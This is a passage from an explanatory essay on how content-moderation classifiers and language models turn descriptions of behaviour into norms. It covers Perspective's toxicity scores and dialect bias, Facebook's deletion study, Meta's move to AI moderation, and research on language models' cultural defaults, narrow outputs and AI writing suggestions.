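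### How Perspective learned what toxic means

The best-documented moderation classifier is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times. Jigsaw is closing it at the end of 2026 because, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

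Perspective's training began with people's reactions to comments. According to Perspective's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, raters placed comments on a scale from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy". The page defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make the reader leave the discussion, so the label was partly a prediction of what readers would do. In one large collection, 3 to 10 people usually rated each comment, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. If 7 out of 10 called a comment toxic, a model might predict a 70% chance that the next reader would too. That prediction describes readers' opinions and doesn't indicate whether the comment should stay up.

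Websites supplied that view by choosing a threshold. Coral, a commenting system in more than 100 newsrooms, used the score to intervene before a comment could do harm (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*). Balagopalan and colleagues give Perspective as an example of a system that uses factual labels to enforce rules against toxic content.

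In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues describe several gaps between the labels and the way people used the score. Jigsaw's public definition required a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions to raters required only one of the two. A rude remark that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic. The definition's assumption that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful, since an experiment that removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds found that those people spent less time on social media.

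Jigsaw had scaled the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Real discussions are mostly milder, so a score of 0.7 did not mean that a comment had a 70% chance of being toxic. Suppose 0.7 was the right probability for that collection, which is odds of 7 to 3. On a website where only 5% of comments are toxic, multiplying those odds by 5/95 gives a probability of about 11%. If that website deleted everything above 0.7, believing it was at least 70% sure each time, it would be wrong about most of the comments scoring just above 0.7.

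Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test sentences with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A website that had kept the same threshold would have relaxed its rule without knowing it. This suggests that automation doesn't always slow revision, though moderators are unlikely to welcome changes made without their knowledge.

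Researchers first used Perspective's score to measure toxicity, then came to treat it as the definition. They labeled data with it, trained new classifiers on the labels, and graded those classifiers by how well they matched the score. They also used it to filter language models' training text and to test the models afterwards. A new system that copied Perspective's mistakes would do better on such a test than one that corrected them. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the field's working definition of toxicity had narrowed to one system's threshold.

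### Whose manners the classifier learned

One of those mistakes concerned dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that, in several widely used collections of labelled tweets, raters had more often marked tweets as toxic when they had features of African American English. Models trained on the labels were up to twice as likely to call such tweets offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data.

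In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested tools newer than these models, including Perspective, on written and spoken English and still found bias in most of them.

Sap and colleagues also told some raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, and those raters became significantly less likely to call it offensive. So at least part of the problem was that raters had applied their own conventions to people with different ones. A word that is an insult in one group may be an ordinary greeting in another, and a rater who sees a single tweet doesn't know who is talking to whom. Perspective also received each comment without that information, and in effect judged some groups' comments by another group's conventions.

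*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises later research by Sap and colleagues, which found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

A classifier can also learn a prohibition that no rater held. Early versions of Perspective gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". Words for identities appeared disproportionately often in abusive training comments, so the model treated the words themselves as signs of abuse. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw's team had checked the raters' labels before release but missed the problem, and users found it. Jigsaw then published the failure and ran a public competition to fix it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider. Until a website noticed the problem, it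 could be enforcing a rule against saying that one is gay, even though neither the website, Jigsaw nor the raters had proposed such a rule.

### Learning unwritten rules from removals

On Reddit, which has many separate communities, a classifier can learn from moderators' past actions. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes several layers of authority on the site. Reddit's employees enforce site-wide rules, while volunteer moderators write and enforce their own community's rules, often with a program called AutoModerator. Ordinary members vote comments up or down, which affects how many people see them.

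The written rules leave out a lot. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) points out that two communities may both tell members to be civil yet remove quite different comments, and that newcomers can learn the difference only by spending time there. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues used violations to study these unwritten norms and found that some held across the site while others were specific to certain communities. The following year they published Crossmod, a system that learns from moderators' past removals in many communities and helps moderators elsewhere find comments to remove.

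A removal is a decision by someone with authority that a comment broke the rules, so training on removals avoids the problem in Balagopalan's experiment. It also comes closer to capturing an injunctive norm than anything a lender or a warehouse records. But like the restaurant's bookings, the record leaves out the reasons. Moderators may have left a comment up because they thought it acceptable, forgave a regular member or didn't see it.

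Such a system could therefore harden a norm even if it predicted moderators' decisions perfectly. Suppose moderators would remove 100 comments a day if they saw them but notice only 40. A program that finds all 100 would leave the moderators' standard unchanged but make removal two and a half times as likely. Members used to the old odds would feel the community had become stricter. A system that learns from many communities might also bring one community's habits into another, though Crossmod leaves the decision to local moderators, who can ignore a bad suggestion.

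*Decoding the Rule Book* goes further and tries to write down the hidden criteria. For each community, it trains a model that scores expressions by how likely they are to lead to removal. The scores could help newcomers learn what the moderators will object to. But if moderators used them to make a list of banned phrases, a norm that had depended on context would become a rule about words.

### What happens after a deletion

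Moderation offers better evidence on the fourth step, conformity, than lending or warehouse work does. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, studied 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so that people could see them only by changing a setting. It deleted those that scored above a higher threshold and sent the writers a warning.

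Comments just below the deletion threshold are much like those just above it, so they show what would have happened without the deletion. Other systems and user reports also affect what Facebook deletes, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion without making it certain. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. If the chance jumps by 50 percentage points and later violations fall by 0.06 per person, the effect of a deletion is 0.12 fewer violations per person.

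| Group | Later comments that Facebook hid or deleted: level just below the threshold | Effect of deletion | All later comments: level just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | 1.5 | −0.95 | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | 13 | −4.6 |

First-time offenders soon went back to commenting about as much as before. After four weeks there was no detectable effect on how much they wrote, but they still had fewer comments hidden or deleted. People who had already broken the rules once also could not post for a day, and they too mostly had fewer comments hidden or deleted afterwards. In short threads, deleting a comment also had this effect on other participants, although Facebook leaves no sign that a deleted comment existed. Those participants may have behaved better because they had no threat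 to reply to. Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding a comment had no clear effect anywhere.

Part of the improvement in short threads came from people posting fewer comments. Based on the table's figures, the number of later comments per thread that Facebook acted on fell from 1.5 to roughly 0.5, but their share of all later comments fell much less, from about 5.4% to about 3.8%.

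The researchers also counted only the violations that Facebook caught. Someone who learned to make the same threats in words that the classifier missed would look reformed in this data, like the Chinese riders who marked orders as delivered while waiting for the lift. The researchers didn't measure whether people stopped making harmless jokes that resemble threats, so the study can't show that speech became less varied. It does show that an automatic penalty changes what people do next. The contrast with hiding suggests that the warning mattered, but Facebook always sent it with a deletion, so the study can't separate their effects.

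### Language models that read the policy

Since 2025, platforms have been moving towards language models that apply a written policy. The platform puts the policy into the prompt, the text that instructs the model, and the model decides whether each post breaks it. One such model is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a developer's policy and returns a decision with an explanation (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*). Platforms can use such a model without first labelling thousands of posts, and may be able to change a rule by editing one sentence.

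Cost has limited the use of large models for moderation. *CoPE* (2025) notes that a call to a leading model often costs a few cents, which is too much for a platform that makes billions of decisions a day, and offers a small model trained to follow whatever policy it receives. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes another solution, in which the model decides easy cases by itself and gives reasons on hard ones to a person, who then decides.

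Meta has made the largest publicly known shift from human moderators to AI. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on systems built on language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). By June these models were handling about half of the review requests that had gone to people, according to a Financial Times report summarised by 凤凰网科技 (*Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, 2026). Meta may cut human review by more than 90% for some kinds of content.

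Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its written rules are staying the same and only the enforcement is changing. The company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before using it. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

Meta also publishes its precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. To estimate it, reviewers decide whether each post in a sample of those actions broke the policy. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says a third person may settle a disagreement between two reviewers. The reviewers are asked about violations, as Balagopalan and colleagues recommend for testing. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to figures quoted by Social Media Today.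 By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

So roughly one enforcement action in eleven was still a mistake. Meta prefers to point out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both can be true because Meta removes less than 1% of content. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean hundreds of millions of wrong removals. The precision figures cover human reviewers and older systems as well, so the improvement on Instagram may not be due to language models.

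*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a worse account that employees gave the Guardian. They said the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. The two accounts could both be true, because average results can improve while results for a small language get worse.

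Users can still appeal, and people usually handle the appeals. Meta says that people make the final decision when a user contests the loss of an account. This preserves some discretion, but only for users who know they can appeal and take the trouble to do it, and a successful appeal corrects only one case. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, is still working on the guidance for this kind of moderation that it announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

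A model can be too strict even after reading the policy. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests on moderation data from a working system. The model looked up relevant rules before deciding, and some of those rules led it to flag harmless posts. This resembles the error in Balagopalan's experiment, since a rule can match the words of a post that a person would allow.

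Such errors may also be harder for outsiders to see if language models measure how common violations are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that makes this estimate by having a language model label a sample of posts, with checks against a set of trusted labels. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would use AI for this too. Estimates also depend heavily on how posts are labelled. When Meta changed how it trained its human reviewers, the measured share of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to the change in review. If similar models both remove posts and count violations, they may share blind spots, which would make the removals look better than they are.

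### Rules that platforms impose openly

A reader could fairly object that moderation doesn't belong in this argument. Facebook chose to ban incitement and publishes the ban, so a classifier that enforces it isn't turning a description into a requirement.

This objection is right about a model that accurately applies a published policy, and in that case the first step of the thesis fails. For the same reason, the Facebook study is evidence only about penalties and conformity. But the objection doesn't apply to Perspective, whose raters reported their reactions to comments and wrote no rules. It also doesn't apply to a system that infers a Reddit community's norms from past removals, because the moderators had never written those norms down.

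Even a published policy leaves room for interpretation. In its 2022 policy on violence, Facebook acknowledged that people often threaten each other without meaning it, and said it removed language that "incites or facilitates serious violence". In legal terms this is a standard, so somebody has to decide what counts as serious. Scoring comments against a threshold makes that decision in advance for every comment. Facebook published the standard, but users can't look up the threshold, which depends partly on how labellers answered the question they were given.

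Neumann and colleagues expect communities to reword guidelines that a language model misapplies, so that the policy itself gradually changes to suit the model. They also worry that moderators who no longer apply the rules themselves will lose touch with how their community is changing. These are predictions, and they offer no measurements of either effect. However, a community that can change a rule by editing a prompt may revise it more often than one that has to retrain its volunteers.

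### The case for consistent enforcement

Discretion in moderation can be very unfair to users. In Röttger's experiment, two people going by their own opinions disagreed about one post in four. If they had been moderators, whether those posts stayed up would have depended on who reviewed them. Two people following detailed guidelines disagreed about only one in sixteen. Users can also read guidelines and argue with them, which they can't do with a moderator's private sense of what is hateful. The research on raters' racist beliefs suggests that some of what looks like tolerance for context is tolerance for abuse of particular people.

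Software can reduce this unfairness. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia which found that automatically flagging suspect edits led to fairer treatment of editors, although the effects vary between language editions. Automation also spares people from reading threats and looking at violent images all day.

A platform could avoid treating features as violations by asking labellers whether posts break the rule, giving them detailed guidelines, and including people who know the dialects involved. A model trained on their answers would be consistent and keep more of the benefit of the doubt. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend labels of roughly this kind but admit that they cost much more than ready-made ones.

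A consistent model also repeats its mistakes. If one human moderator misunderstands a joke and removes it, another may leave the same joke up the next day, but a model that misreads the joke can remove it wherever it appears. For a short time at the end of 2025, a single bug more than doubled the number of posts that Meta wrongly removed.

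## The cultural defaults of language models

A chatbot asked what to take to a dinner party may suggest a bottle of wine, even if the user hasn't said where the party is or who is hosting it. This is a cultural default, meaning the answer, style or judgement a language model gives when the user hasn't asked for a particular one. A default sets no threshold for the user to meet, and a user who dislikes it can ignore it or ask again. Defaults therefore start out much less like enforced rules than a minimum credit score does. Any influence they have comes from repetition, because a few models answer the same questions for many people.

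### How a default arises

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. People write a lot about some habits and hardly mention others, so this text is a distorted record of what they do. Schneier on Security's *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026) compares it to surviving Latin. Cicero wrote 10% of surviving Latin, and his work contains 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic", which has led modern readers to think that Romans in general cared deeply about theirs. Sourati (2026) reviews evidence that language models reproduce the dominant styles in their training text and push others aside.

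Developers then train the model to answer questions instead of merely continuing text. In instruction tuning, it learns from example answers. In preference training, raters or another model compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This can turn a majority taste into the only answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer wine as the suggestion and 40% prefer a dessert, and training rewards each answer by the share of raters who prefer it. A model that suggests wine 60% of the time and dessert 40% of the time earns an average reward of

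0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A model that always suggests wine receives a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards suggesting only wine, even if no rater thinks dessert is a mistake. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the trained model may not suggest wine every time.

When a user asks a question, the model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If training has raised the probability of "wine" to 99%, nearly every user gets that answer.

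A model's default can match what most people do and still leave out what everyone else does. It can also lean towards what people ought to do, or exaggerate how harshly they treat those who don't do it. A model may avoid one of these errors and make another, so each needs its own test.

### Predicting the average American judgement

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours, such as flirting or reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride, to make 555 scenarios. They used ratings from 555 Americans, each of whom had judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating of each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and every participant's own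 ratings were further off. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, the only ratings participants could give, GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of them, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models because they had to predict the average while the people gave their own opinions. Haggstrom (2025) explains in *LLM knowledge of social norms* that good performance here means being close to the average judgement. A woman who thinks that singing on a bus is fine counts as inaccurate, even if she knows that most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues answer that people who rate appropriateness are largely estimating a shared standard anyway.

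A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), addresses the objection more directly by comparing six models with 320 people who also had to estimate the average. The models still clearly beat the average person, partly because many people gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even when asked what the population thought.

The follow-up also found that different models make similar mistakes, as in some examples from the earlier study. Americans rated reading in church at 6.4, probably thinking of hymns and prayers, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also guessed too low, although GPT-5 guessed too high. All four models rated mumbling at the movies between 2 and 3 points too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognize the cinema as an exception, where mumbling is the considerate way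 to talk.

Shared mistakes limit what anyone can gain by consulting several models. If each model's errors have variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n models has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The six correlations between the four models ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.49. At that level of correlation, averaging any number of models can't reduce the typical error below about 70% (√0.49) of a single model's. If people's errors were unrelated, averaging 25 people would cut the typical error to a fifth of one person's. In practice, the follow-up found that averaging models helped little, averaging people helped a great deal, and averaging a mixture of both worked best. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) likewise found that adding more models soon stopped helping, while adding more people continued to help. A user who checks one chatbot's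 advice against another's may therefore get the same mistake from both.

A model can estimate the average rating perfectly and still miss how much people disagree. Suppose half of a cinema audience rates kissing there at 4 and the other half at 5. The average is 4.5. If half the audience rates it at 0 and the other half at 9, the average is still 4.5, but a couple who kiss will appal half the people around them. Strimling's test scores only the average, so a model that answers 4.5 gets a perfect score in both cases. The test can't distinguish a model that represents the second audience from one that would describe everybody as mildly doubtful.

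### One answer where people give many

A model can describe a disagreement correctly and still fail to reproduce it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, in 200 separate requests, for an answer that should be A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the whole distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

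These failures were measured by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for one distribution to match another. A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has a distance of 0.3.

They found the same problem with real opinions. For 100 questions from surveys of Americans, they had GPT-4o answer as 100 imaginary people, each with a given age, sex, race, education, income and party. The distance between its answers and the real ones averaged 0.46. Asking the model in a single request to describe how Americans would answer cut this to 0.22. In 57% of the cases they tested repeatedly, the same imaginary person gave the same answer all 50 times. A real person would also mostly repeat herself, so the distance of 0.46 is better evidence, because real people with the same age, income and party disagree with one another much more than the simulated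 ones did.

Training after the first stage made the narrowing worse. Jang and colleagues compared three small open models before and after their developers tuned them to follow instructions. The average distance from five simple target distributions rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. For OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from every stage, it rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example answers, to 0.41 after preference training and to 0.44 after a last round of reinforcement learning. More first-stage training didn't have this effect, as a version of Qwen trained on trillions of additional words and symbols, mostly code, scored 0.17.

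Preference training seems to contribute, but it can't be the only cause, because the Mistral model reportedly had none based on human feedback. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports that preference training made models less varied than versions without it, and that no model was close to being as varied as people.

Developers can try to restore variety by raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities. A model gives each possible answer a raw score. If the top two scores differ by a gap g, the odds between those answers at temperature T are

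e^(g/T) to 1

Jang and colleagues found gaps of more than 14 on some targets, which means odds of over a million to one at the normal temperature of 1. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of 14 / ln(7/3), or about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

Newer models differ widely in how varied their answers are. In the random-number test, GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times. GPT-5.4 still missed three of the five target distributions by more than 0.2.

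Changing the request also helps. VentureBeat describes a method that makes the output much more varied by having the user ask for several answers with their probabilities. Jang and colleagues reduced the distance on the opinion questions by 21% just by rewording each question and shuffling the options. But hardly anyone asking what to take to dinner will think to request several answers with probabilities.

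### Whose culture the default resembles

A single answer matters more if it suits some societies better than others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) draws on a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 scenarios from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario.

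| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the surveyed spread | Average correlation with surveyed differences | Average rating minus surveyed rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | −0.44 |

The models understated the differences between societies by more than half and often got wrong which ones were stricter. This is compatible with the good results for the United States, because a model can do well within a single society by correctly predicting, for example, that laughing is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral. Predicting differences between societies requires information about each one, and most of that information seems to be missing from the model or hard to extract.

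The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences when an act might seem vulgar. Asking in the local language helped a little, but not for Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between those two countries in either English or Arabic.

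The researchers also asked for ratings without naming a society, which is the most direct test of a cultural default. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the same model's ratings for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The unnamed ratings matched actual American norms less well. In the survey data, the United States was only between the 4th and the 24th closest of the 90 societies.

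About 70% of the survey's participants were students, so the sample wasn't representative, but this probably doesn't explain the poor results. The survey's answers on belief in God closely matched those from representative samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates.

An Algerian who asks a chatbot about local manners may therefore get an answer that would fit many other countries. This is the same kind of error as averaging harvest terms across Indian villages. Naming the country doesn't reliably fix it, but *LoSoNA* (2026) found that some models can infer a group's norms from that group's earlier conversations when the prompt tells them to look for norms.

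### A pull towards the ideal

A default may also present what people ought to do as if it were what they do. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's answers mix a statistical norm with an ideal. To test this, they asked models for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind on each topic. For hours of television a day, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36, an ideal of 1.85 and a first number of 3.25, slightly below the average and so closer to the ideal.

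In the first version of *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), GPT-4's first number fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 topics, more than one would expect by chance. But the numbers themselves look suspicious, such as 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day, 3.2 for hours of sleep and 3.05 for minutes spent on social media. With the randomness set to zero, most answers were exactly 3. For most topics, the average is above 3 and the ideal is below the average, so a habit of giving small numbers would look like a pull towards the ideal. By the paper's figures, a program that always answered 3 would have landed on the ideal side for 26 topics, two more than GPT-4.

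A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, with an average of about 45. In some prompts, glubbing was healthy and people who did more of it got better grades. In others, it was unhealthy and people who did less got better grades. When asked for the first number that came to mind, GPT-4 gave answers that averaged 46.7 hours when glubbing was good and 36.5 when it was bad. Its estimates of the average stayed close to the true figure in both cases. When the researchers left the grades out or assigned them at random, the first number didn't shift significantly.

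A habit of answering 3 can't produce that result. The result could still come partly from the wording, because a model trained to be helpful may make a recommendation when a prompt begins with medical advice.

The published version extended the test to 500 concepts and 15 models. According to the researchers' summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the answers again leaned towards the ideal, and more strongly in larger models and after instruction tuning. When GPT-4 acted as a doctor, it recommended recovery times shorter than its own average more often than expected by chance. Testing more concepts makes a chance result less likely, but it wouldn't correct for a tendency to give small numbers, so the test with the invented hobby remains more convincing.

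GPT-4's ideals were stricter than people's. It gave an ideal of zero for 19 of the 36 topics, including swearing and lies told in a week, while people in an earlier study gave zero for only one of 40. People's ideal share of high-school students who drink underage was nearly 14%, compared with zero for GPT-4. The researchers leave open whether such ideals come from the training text or from later training.

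Suppose a guest asks how late people usually arrive for dinner, and a model that leans towards the ideal says "five minutes". He asked about a descriptive norm (what people do) and got something closer to an injunctive one (what people think they should do), but he can't tell unless he already knows his friends' habits.

### Expecting more punishment than people do

A model can be right that people disapprove of an act and still be wrong about what they would do about it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a dataset called NormReact. The test follows the view of Bicchieri, a co-author, that a norm depends partly on whether people expect others to punish a breach.

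The researchers took 450 breaches of everyday norms from a collection based largely on Reddit posts, such as a man wearing his friend's underwear, and wrote each with a male and a female offender. Each of 871 raters judged three scenarios, saying what the offender and any observers would feel, what the observers would do, and what they should do. The observers were close friends and family, looser acquaintances such as coworkers, or strangers. They might do nothing, gossip, confront the offender verbally or physically, tell an authority, keep away, or praise or celebrate the act.

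Raters expected a lot of restraint, especially from people who hardly knew the offender. They expected close friends and family to do nothing in 22% of cases, acquaintances in 38% and strangers in 60%. They expected direct confrontation from close friends and family in 35% of cases, from acquaintances in 12.5% and from strangers in 8%. Strangers often have no standing to object. The offender's gender made no reliable difference.

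Rai and colleagues put the same questions to three leading commercial models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) and three smaller models that anyone can download (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B). The models predicted sanctions where people expected none, and their predictions became less reliable as the observer became more distant. The smaller models in particular exaggerated gossip among acquaintances. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers tended to switch from gossip to verbal confrontation. People expected some gossip but didn't approve of it, and they preferred restraint in answer to both questions.

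The stronger models were harsh in only some respects. All three commercial models and GPT-OSS shifted towards "do nothing" when the observer was a stranger. GPT-5.2 and Gemini rated the acts about as wrong as people did, and Claude rated them less wrong. Claude was also relatively cautious about predicting anger, contempt and disgust from strangers. When it predicted such a reaction, it was right 80% of the time, but it identified only 73% of the cases in which people expected one. Llama identified 96% of those cases and was right 69% of the time.

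The narrow range of model output doesn't readily explain the harshness. People expected inaction by strangers in 60% of cases, so a model that gave the most common human answer would tend to predict too much inaction. Rai and colleagues suggest other causes, including training text with more outrage than everyday tolerance, and later training that rewards decisive answers or open condemnation, but they didn't test these explanations.

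The human figures are also predictions, not observations of what people did. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how much others enforce norms. If that happened here, real observers are even more tolerant than the figures suggest, and the models are further off. The study covers only American norms, did not vary the wording of the prompt, and had as few as three raters for some scenarios.

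Some evidence suggests that newer models are strict. In Eriksson's survey of 90 societies, all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale spanning five points. The gap was twice as large for GPT-5.4 as for GPT-5. However, these ratings measure disapproval, and a model could exaggerate disapproval and still be right about how rarely people act on it.

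Wrongly predicting that a stranger will confront someone for breaking a norm is also different from enforcing the norm. To learn whether an AI agent would enforce norms, researchers would have to show it a breach, give it a way to act, such as reporting the offender or refusing to help them, and count how often it did so. They would also need to know how often people in the same position would do nothing.

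A model's judgements of people could matter even if it never acts on them, because users may ask it whom to trust or help. Pires (2025) found that different models judge people by different norms, and that these differences could significantly change how often people cooperate. The study also found that prompts, especially ones that state a goal, could shift the judgements.

Forecasts of punishment could have a similar influence. Rai and colleagues worry that people who rely on such forecasts may come to think their communities are harsher than they really are. A woman who dislikes a local custom might ask a chatbot what would happen if she ignored it, and read that her neighbours would gossip and confront her. If she believed the forecast and kept following the custom because of it, her neighbours would have one more reason to believe that she approves, as in Bicchieri's example of the veil.

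## Uptake: whether people adopt what models suggest

Uptake is the extent to which people or institutions adopt, reuse or keep what a model produces. A chatbot's forecast that the neighbours will gossip can affect a custom only if people believe it and act on it. Likewise, a gift it recommends or a sentence it drafts can affect a custom only if people give the gift or use the sentence.

Suppose a guest asks a chatbot what to take to dinner and it suggests a bottle of wine. At this point he has only been exposed to the suggestion. If he buys a bottle, he has used the suggestion once. If he takes wine to the next dinner without asking again, he is reusing the suggestion unassisted, which Liapis and Panagopoulos call appropriation. If his dining club then adds "please bring a bottle" to its standard invitation, an institution has retained the suggestion, and it will reach members who have never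 used a chatbot.

Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that exposure or a single use is not enough to change a practice. They say institutions matter most, because institutions put wording into templates and style guides that people go on using. Small changes can add up this way. If a council has a model rewrite a random 5% of its standard letters every year and keeps the results, the model will have rewritten about 40% of them after ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

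### Writing with suggestions on the screen

Most experiments on AI writing measure only one-time use. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they wrote, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing Tab. They accepted only 12% of the suggestions, but suggested text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one.

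The suggestions made Indian and American essays more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. The Indians moved further towards the Americans' unassisted style than the Americans moved towards the Indians'. The significance tests overstate how certain this is, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

In a second test, which is easier to interpret, the researchers trained a classifier to tell from the leave request whether the writer was Indian or American. It was right 82.9% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 60% when they wrote with them. Since 55% of the people with suggestions were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have done almost as well for that group.

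People's choice of topic changed much less. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first, yet only 5 of the 36 Indian participants with suggestions chose it, compared with 3 of the 24 without. Others wrote about Diwali, but those with suggestions described it differently. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one with suggestions described family gatherings and happiness. Writers like the second had accepted the model's phrasing even though they rejected the festival it suggested. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the change, since errors in the Indian essays did not fall significantly.

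*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found something similar when people wrote short analyses. Those who had seen an AI suggestion came closer to its wording, structure and sentiment, but not consistently to its overall meaning. The effect was strongest when the suggestion was a complete answer rather than an outline.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) tested what people later wrote by themselves, which neither of the experiments above did. When students could use AI for an essay, the share of text that a detector classified as AI-generated was 22 percentage points higher than the 6.6% among students who were not allowed to use it. A week later both groups wrote another essay without AI, and the difference had disappeared. A detector could miss a few borrowed habits, but most of the change evidently came from using AI for that one essay.

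### Opinions, and how long they last

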